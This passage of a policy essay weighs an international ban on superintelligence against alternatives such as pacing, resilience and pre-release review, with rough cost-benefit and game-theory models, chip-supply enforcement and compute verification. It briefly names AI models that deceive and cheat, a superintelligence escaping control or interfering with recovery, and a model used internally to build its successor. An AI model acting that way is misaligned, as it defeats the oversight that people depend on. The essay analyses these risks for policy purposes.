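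The project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standard unevenly. They want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. They could answer that the remedies for lost trust are milder and so can rest on weaker evidence.

Opponents of a ban can best reply that leaving people free is the default in a liberal society and does not depend on a probability. Ohm agrees that the burden of proof belongs to those who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology. But that determines only who must make the case. Anyone who judges the case for a ban too weak must have some idea of how much danger would justify one.

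In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "extraordinary" government measures, which are harder to justify. Such measures tend to act before any harm has occurred, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal democratic procedure. A ban on superintelligence would clearly act before any harm. It would mostly avoid burdening people who are not directly responsible, because a developer that lost control of its own system would be directly responsible. If a legislature passed the ban, it would not bypass normal democratic procedure.

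Narayanan and Kapoor had criminal misuse of AI in mind, and they would probably reply that a ban would need ever more restrictions to support it. They cite encryption software, which the US government once limited for export, even opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

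### A rough calculation

A simple model helps to separate the disagreement about timelines from the others. A ban is worth having if

p × q × e × L > (1 − p) × C1 + p × C2

The left side is the ban's expected benefit, where p is the chance that, without a ban, someone would build superintelligence this decade, q is the chance of catastrophe if they did, e is the share of that risk the ban would remove, and L is the loss from a catastrophe. The right side is the ban's expected cost, where C1 is the cost if superintelligence is far off and C2 is the cost if it is near.

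All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that q is 10%, e is 50%, L is 1,000 and C2 is 20. A narrow ban, which prohibits only superintelligence, has a C1 of 1 because it would stop very little that anyone could otherwise do. A broad ban, which also stops a great deal of useful AI, has a C1 of 20.

| Chance of superintelligence this decade | Ban | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth having? |
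|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 25 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 50% | Broad | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| 5% | Narrow | 2.5 | 1.95 | Yes |
| 5% | Broad | 2.5 | 20 | No |

With these numbers, the broad ban is warranted only if p is above 40%, while the narrow one is warranted once p is a little over 3%. Doubt about timelines can therefore defeat the case for a broad ban without defeating the case for a narrow one. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, which amounts to saying that C1 is high. That is plausible for a ban like Sanders and Casar's, which would pause many systems nowhere near superintelligence, but much less plausible for a ban on superintelligence alone.

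If the ban removed only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, the expected benefit would fall to 5 in the first two rows and 0.5 in the others, and none of the four bans would be worth having. Shorter timelines would not change this, because even if superintelligence were certain to arrive this decade, the benefit would be 10 and the cost 20. With these figures, even if p were 1, a ban would be worth having only if it removed more than a fifth of the risk, and whether it could do so depends on enforcement.

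In the model, if p is 50%, the narrow ban is worth having whenever q is above 4.2%. Someone who accepts the other numbers but opposes that ban is therefore acting as if q were lower, even if they would never name a figure.

The calculation leaves out a third option, waiting and imposing a ban later if the evidence of danger grows. This is probably a sceptic's best argument. Waiting avoids the harm a mistaken ban would do, and later legislators would know better what to prohibit. But it works only if the warning comes early enough for legislators to pass a law and persuade other countries to do the same. If AI research is already accelerating as METR reports, the warning might be short. The model also excludes any catastrophe a ban might prevent after this decade, which makes a lasting ban look slightly worse than it should.

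### The people a delay would not save

Some objections to a ban would apply whether superintelligence were five years away or fifty. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work persuaded many people to fear superintelligence, raises one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths.

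His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

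The alternative in that calculation is never to build superintelligence, which few supporters of a conditional ban want. Bostrom's next model is more relevant to them, because it asks how long to wait. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but more people die in the meantime. In this model, the best moment to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to

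(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching at once if it starts at 10%, which is already below the threshold.

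Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. He expects safety research to make its fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. On that view, a ban that stopped development earlier would use up the delay when it was least useful.

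The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and argues that most of them would refuse to risk everyone's death for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

Counting future generations would change the answer greatly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the author, apparently Bostrom, says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to what anyone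 should do, but Bostrom is right that delay leads to deaths.

That loss belongs in C2. If it raised C2 above 50 in the rough calculation, no ban in the table would be worth having, however near superintelligence was. But this argument is of little use to a sceptic, because if superintelligence is 50 years away, a narrow ban that ends after ten years delays no cures.

### Power and credibility

A universal ban would need an authority with power over everyone. thezvi describes Dean Ball as worried that global coordination would create an organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a similar objection from the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak. After Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training, Hodak said that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". An inspectorate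 with such powers would be dangerous even if nobody were close to building superintelligence.

Some of this danger depends on how governments write the ban. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the armed forces, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A ban without the exemption would avoid that problem, but governments would be less likely to accept it. Allowing development to continue can also concentrate power. Ohm criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for saying too little about the few companies and investors who would profit from AGI.

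A false alarm could also make people less willing to listen to the next one. thezvi was glad in 2023 that the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a six-month pause, but now thinks the letter was a mistake. Developers went on to train much more powerful models than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future systems. Bostrom fears that pausing too early could have the same effect, because people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

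This cost does depend partly on timelines, since it arises when the danger does not appear by the predicted date. In the rough calculation it would increase C1, and at a p of 5%, raising C1 from 1 to 1.6 would be enough to make the narrow ban fail. Campaigners could reduce the cost by giving reasons for a ban that do not depend on a date. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, says that action "can't wait until 2027". Her opponents will probably cite that statement if 2027 passes without incident.

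### Four combinations

People's views on timing do not determine their views on a ban.

| | Wants a ban or something close to one | Opposes a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks superintelligence may be near | Andrea Miotti, Daniel Kokotajlo, Yassamin Ansari | Dario Amodei |
| Thinks it is probably far off, or that current methods will not reach it | Gary Marcus, in part | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Yann LeCun, Sriram Krishnan |

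Kokotajlo signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* and called it "basically common sense". Miotti also rejects Amodei's alternative of slowing the path to superintelligence, because he thinks it would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Amodei could reply that a slower path gives researchers more time to make the systems safe, which would help unless that is impossible.

Krishnan thinks superintelligence is far off, but his objection to the Statement still makes sense if he expects any such ban to become broad in practice. The Sanders–Casar bill gives some support to that expectation.

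Marcus comes closest to being a sceptic who wants a ban. He signed the 2023 call for a pause but not the statement two months later that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that poorly controlled AI posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones. In September 2026 he rejected the Sanders–Casar bill, but not a temporary pause. Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he asked the public to stop using the technology. He thought the laboratories might be exaggerating the risks, but said they had no serious plan to deal with the real ones.

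People who think superintelligence is far off but want an outright ban are harder to find, although the third row of the calculation suggests that their position is reasonable. This may be because people who expect superintelligence late, or never, also tend to think that humans could control advanced AI. LeCun is not concerned about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge. They may therefore oppose a ban as much because of a low q as because of a low p. A sceptic who put q at 1% and accepted the other invented numbers would reject every ban in the table, even if superintelligence were certain to arrive next year.

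## Enforcing a ban, and the alternatives to it

In the rough calculation, a ban had to remove more than a fifth of the risk to be worth having, even if superintelligence was certain to arrive this decade. A ban could remove that much only if governments could find and stop the people who broke it. The most advanced AI still needs an enormous number of specialised chips, so governments would not have to watch everyone who writes software.

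### Where the chips come from

The argument that governments could enforce a ban starts with how few companies make advanced AI chips. Miotti points out that the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, who worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, estimates that only about three factories in the world produce the part of the chip that does the calculations. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave these factories.

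Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

Small sites are much harder to find. The version of the treaty Scher presented would have let people keep about eight H100s, worth $200,000 to $300,000, without reporting them. He hopes that most companies would register larger collections and that whistleblowers would expose some of the companies that didn't, but he admits that other countries would struggle to verify this. The treaty would therefore let one country demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

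Chip smuggling is a serious threat to a low cap on compute, but a much smaller one to a ban on the very largest projects, which need far more chips. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. About 800 of them could therefore finish a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, within a year, and smugglers could hide that many in a warehouse. Finishing a run of 10^27 operations in a year would take about 80,000 chips and as much electricity as 80,000 homes use.

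### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who had found a data centre would still need to know whether its owner was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The simplest method would be to build chips that report what they are computing. But the owner, possibly a government, would have the chips and could tamper with them, and Scher says current chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

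Another method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In training, each group processes different examples, then shares the adjustments it calculates with the other groups. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending 200 gigabytes each round. This would take about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, so 100,000 rounds would take five years. Answering a question requires sending only a few kilobytes, so ordinary use could continue. However, if researchers found a way to share adjustments only once every 500 rounds, sending them would take under four days in total.

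Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the work that an owner had declared. If the owner had falsified 500 segments and inspectors repeated 1% of all segments, their chance of catching at least one falsified segment would be 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. This would work very well, but only on chips that inspectors knew about.

Scher thought in 2025 that a treaty could forbid large training runs and let people run existing models freely, because nobody had yet trained a dangerous one. If somebody had, he said, inspectors would need to restrict some uses too. That is a bigger problem now that developers use models to help build new ones. Inspectors would have to monitor more the longer governments wait to impose a ban.

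### How fast a compute cap would erode

If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a constant factor each year, then

years until the cap is overtaken = log(today's requirement ÷ cap) / log(yearly factor)

| Cap, as a share of today's requirement | Requirement falls 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| A hundredth | 5 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
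| A thousandth | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The 2.5-fold figure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is an average for matching an old model, so it may be a poor guide to the frontier. A ban might slow the decline in the requirement by preventing large experiments, on which many improvements have depended, but AI could speed it up. If AI compressed two years of such progress into one, the requirement would fall 6.25-fold a year and would reach a cap set at a hundredth of today's level in two and a half years.

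Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require today, so regulators could not tell which row of the table they were in. They could lower the cap every year, but not forever. To offset ten years of 2.5-fold annual improvements, they would have to cut a cap of 10^25 operations to about 10^21. The 16 H100s that the published treaty leaves unmonitored could perform that many operations in about two days. Changing the threshold can also be slow. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill would require Congress to approve any new definition of the systems it covers, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

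Miotti concludes that governments must act soon because monitoring may become impossible within a few years. But for the same reason, a ban that relied on counting chips might delay superintelligence by only five or ten years. A permanent ban would need to restrict research as well.

### Chips and uranium

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no bottleneck like the one that made nuclear weapons controllable. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a bomb's need for enriched uranium is hard to avoid, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one, and no new method will cut that amount 2.5-fold every year.

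They add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that other states can match the leaders' abilities within months. This is a strong objection to nonproliferation (limiting who can build or obtain an existing capability), but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence. Developers who are behind can learn from the leaders' published methods or train on the answers of the leaders' models (distillation). If the leaders stopped, the others might still catch up, but they would have nobody to copy when they tried to go further.

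Open-weight models would also make a ban harder to enforce. If one was good at AI research, anyone with enough chips could use it to work on a successor. A government might then want to forbid the release of such models. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models, Anthropic called for a crackdown on distillation but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

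Miotti answers doubts about enforcement by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a superintelligence ban has to stop people from building the technology, so non-use is the wrong measure of success. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all first tested theirs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states far lower than it would otherwise have been, but even one failure of a superintelligence ban could be fatal.

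Other precedents are imperfect too. Scher mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and compares the roughly $10 billion market for them with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. Comparing sales with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but AI is clearly worth far more to its makers than those chemicals were to theirs. Nuclear weapons differ from AI because governments own them and can agree to dismantle them, whereas private companies do most AI development.

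### When rivals would keep a promise

Even a government that feared superintelligence might build it if it expected a rival to do so. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the same problem among companies. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt.

A simple game helps to explain when such promises would hold. Suppose that two states value winning the race at 100 and the death of everyone at −1,000. Neither gains anything if both refrain, and each has an even chance of winning if both build. To keep it simple, the risk is the same whether one of them builds or both do. One state's expected results are then:

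| Risk that superintelligence kills everyone | This state's choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | 45 | −2.5 |
| 5% | Refrain | 0 | −50 |
| 20% | Build | −120 | −160 |
| 20% | Refrain | 0 | −200 |

At a 5% risk, each state is better off building, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty would need penalties to hold. At a 20% risk, each state prefers not to build as long as it is confident that the other won't, so reliable inspections might be enough to sustain a treaty.

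*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It accepts that a reckless state might gamble on a 5% risk of killing everyone, but says the real risk is so high that no informed government would take it. A ban would need little enforcement if governments came to believe that. But governments disagree about the risk as much as experts do, and a treaty has to work despite that disagreement.

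### What China has said

China's public statements in 2026 support human control of AI but not a slowdown. After Amodei called for one in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports. China had reason to be suspicious of the plan because it combined safety talks with continued limits on chip exports.

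Later that month, President Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI development should always be "under human control". He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

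The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But three days before the leaders met, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

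None of these agreements limits what either country can build. An incident channel and shared tests could still make a later treaty easier, because each side would learn how the other measures danger. The hardest part of negotiating that treaty would be deciding where to stop. China has reason to reject a freeze at today's level, which would preserve the American lead, and it would be very difficult to persuade Washington to accept one that let China catch up first.

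Miotti proposes that strong countries ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and use their control over the chip supply to deter anyone who refuses. He does not want a global regulator. The plan could start without China, but China would remain free to develop its own chips, and denying it foreign ones would give it more reason to do so.

### Surveillance, licences and force

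Enforcing a ban could become much more intrusive than the ban itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that effective nonproliferation would require governments to restrict open-weight models, decide which models companies could release, and perhaps limit the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of strong measures to say how far they would go. They also warn that other powerful technologies with harmful uses will follow AI, so a government could end up with permanent control over what people may build and publish.

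Scher calls the draft treaty's ban on research "only a little crazy", because the law already forbids some research, such as work on biological weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. But forbidden AI research would be harder to recognise than work on a biological weapon, because a better training method could serve any purpose. Scher considers verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

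Some supporters would also accept war as a last resort. The page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that signatories might have to use military force against a state that pressed ahead, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. A narrow ban therefore has small downsides only if the major powers agree to it. Otherwise the downsides would include the risk of war, which would be especially hard to justify if superintelligence were far off.

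Dean Ball, who feared that the coordination needed for a ban could be worse than the problem, proposed a much lighter law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require the biggest AI developers to disclose how they test for and reduce dangers, and leave courts to compensate people whom AI harms. It would not regulate development at all. This is a sensible way to deal with harms that leave someone able to sue, but its only protection against an irreversible catastrophe would be earlier information.

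### Building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to a ban. They give three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal governance. By these marks, chip export controls are modest, and voluntary testing before release is milder still. Building resilience has none of the three. For example, a hospital can improve its security without limiting anyone's freedom.

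Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and learned to fix problems faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get similar help. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

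Resilience makes sense on almost any timeline, but it depends on people having time to prepare and being able to recover from the worst harms. Those assumptions are reasonable when the threat is criminals using AI, but much less safe when it is a superintelligence that could foresee the recovery and interfere with it. Even without a superintelligence, many institutions would have to act to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far. They still prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which could fail all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

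### Slowing down

Pacing is the main alternative for people who think superintelligence may be near but do not want a ban. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter sought to make slowing down an option and did not ask anyone to do so immediately. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

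Amodei's November plan would put pacing into law. Common Dreams lists its main elements:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a more advanced one
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

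The 60- to 90-day wait would slow development most when AI was improving fastest. If a new generation takes four months to build, the wait would extend that to six or seven months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the wait would extend it to three or four. However fast AI became at research, a company could complete at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improved.

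Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models that deceive and cheat. He says that trying to do this in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Miotti objects that slowing down does not remove the threat. Whether Amodei's argument answers him depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, two years lower it only to about 16%, and reaching 1% takes about 28 years. If research halves the risk each year, two years lower it to 5%. Amodei's claim requires something like the faster rate, which nobody has demonstrated.

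His safety thresholds would bring the two men's positions closer, because development would have to stop if no company could meet them, much as it would under a conditional ban. The two men would probably still disagree about how strict the thresholds should be and whether to stop before any company had failed to meet one.

Others doubt that the companies would apply such rules honestly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could easily meet the formal requirements of a risk assessment without serving its purpose. He adds that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full employee-like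 access they were promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Some AI companies have slowed training without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

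### Access before release

The US government already reviews some models before the public can use them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both until July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

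Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The system is also hard for the public to scrutinise. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not release details. A voluntary test is mild by Narayanan and Kapoor's three criteria, unlike an order that makes a company withdraw its products.

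Miotti has the opposite complaint, that such reviews fall far short because they treat AI as a dangerous weapon rather than as something that could escape everyone's control. They also come too late for one of the dangers that worry him, which is that a company could use a model internally for months to build its successor and never release it. Amodei's plan would cover internal use, which makes it much more relevant to recursive self-improvement.

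### Comparing the options

| Policy | What it would prevent | Cost if superintelligence is far off | Value if it is near | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ban on superintelligence | Anyone building it | Low if limited to superintelligence and the major powers agree; high if it needs research limits or force | Very high if it holds | A state refuses, a secret project succeeds, or training becomes too cheap to monitor |
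| Nonproliferation | Dangerous models spreading to criminals and rival states | Moderate, through lost access and wider government powers | Some delay, but the leaders can continue | Smuggling, theft, distillation or open releases |
| Pacing | AI advancing faster than safety research | Moderate, through later products and benefits | High if the extra time makes AI safe | Companies evade the rules, rivals continue, or the time is too short |
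| US access framework | The release of models the government considers dangerous | Low while voluntary, higher as licensing | Modest, since companies can still use models internally | Officials miss a danger or favour some companies |
| Resilience | Attacks and accidents causing lasting damage | Very low, because it helps anyway | Useful against misuse, but weak against a hostile superintelligence | Governments do too little, or AI advances too quickly |

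These policies can work together. Resilience would reduce the harm from models that already exist, which a ban on superintelligence would leave in use. Pacing could give governments time to negotiate a ban and develop ways to verify it. A ban would be less likely to collapse if it did not also have to prevent every cyberattack.

### Measures with support on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor say people can support transparency, auditing, and safe harbours whether or not they see AI as a normal technology. Safe harbours protect outside researchers from legal action when they test AI systems for dangers. Amodei's plan includes independent testing and audits, and Ball would make the largest developers publish their safety methods. Liability also has wide support. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be responsible for what their agents do, Ball relies on the courts, and Amodei opposes weakening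 existing liability. Ball and Amodei disagree about state laws. Ball would block some of them for three years, while Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would cost little or be useful even if automated AI research turned out to pose no great danger. They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they recommend developing it as an option, along with resilience and technology for verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Verification deserves particular attention because neither a ban nor an international slowdown could work without it, and the methods Scher describes are at an early stage.

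Congress may pass some of these measures soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling, and sees signs of support for whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. Stronger rules will be harder to pass while Trump opposes them. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so overriding a veto would take 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 more in the House.
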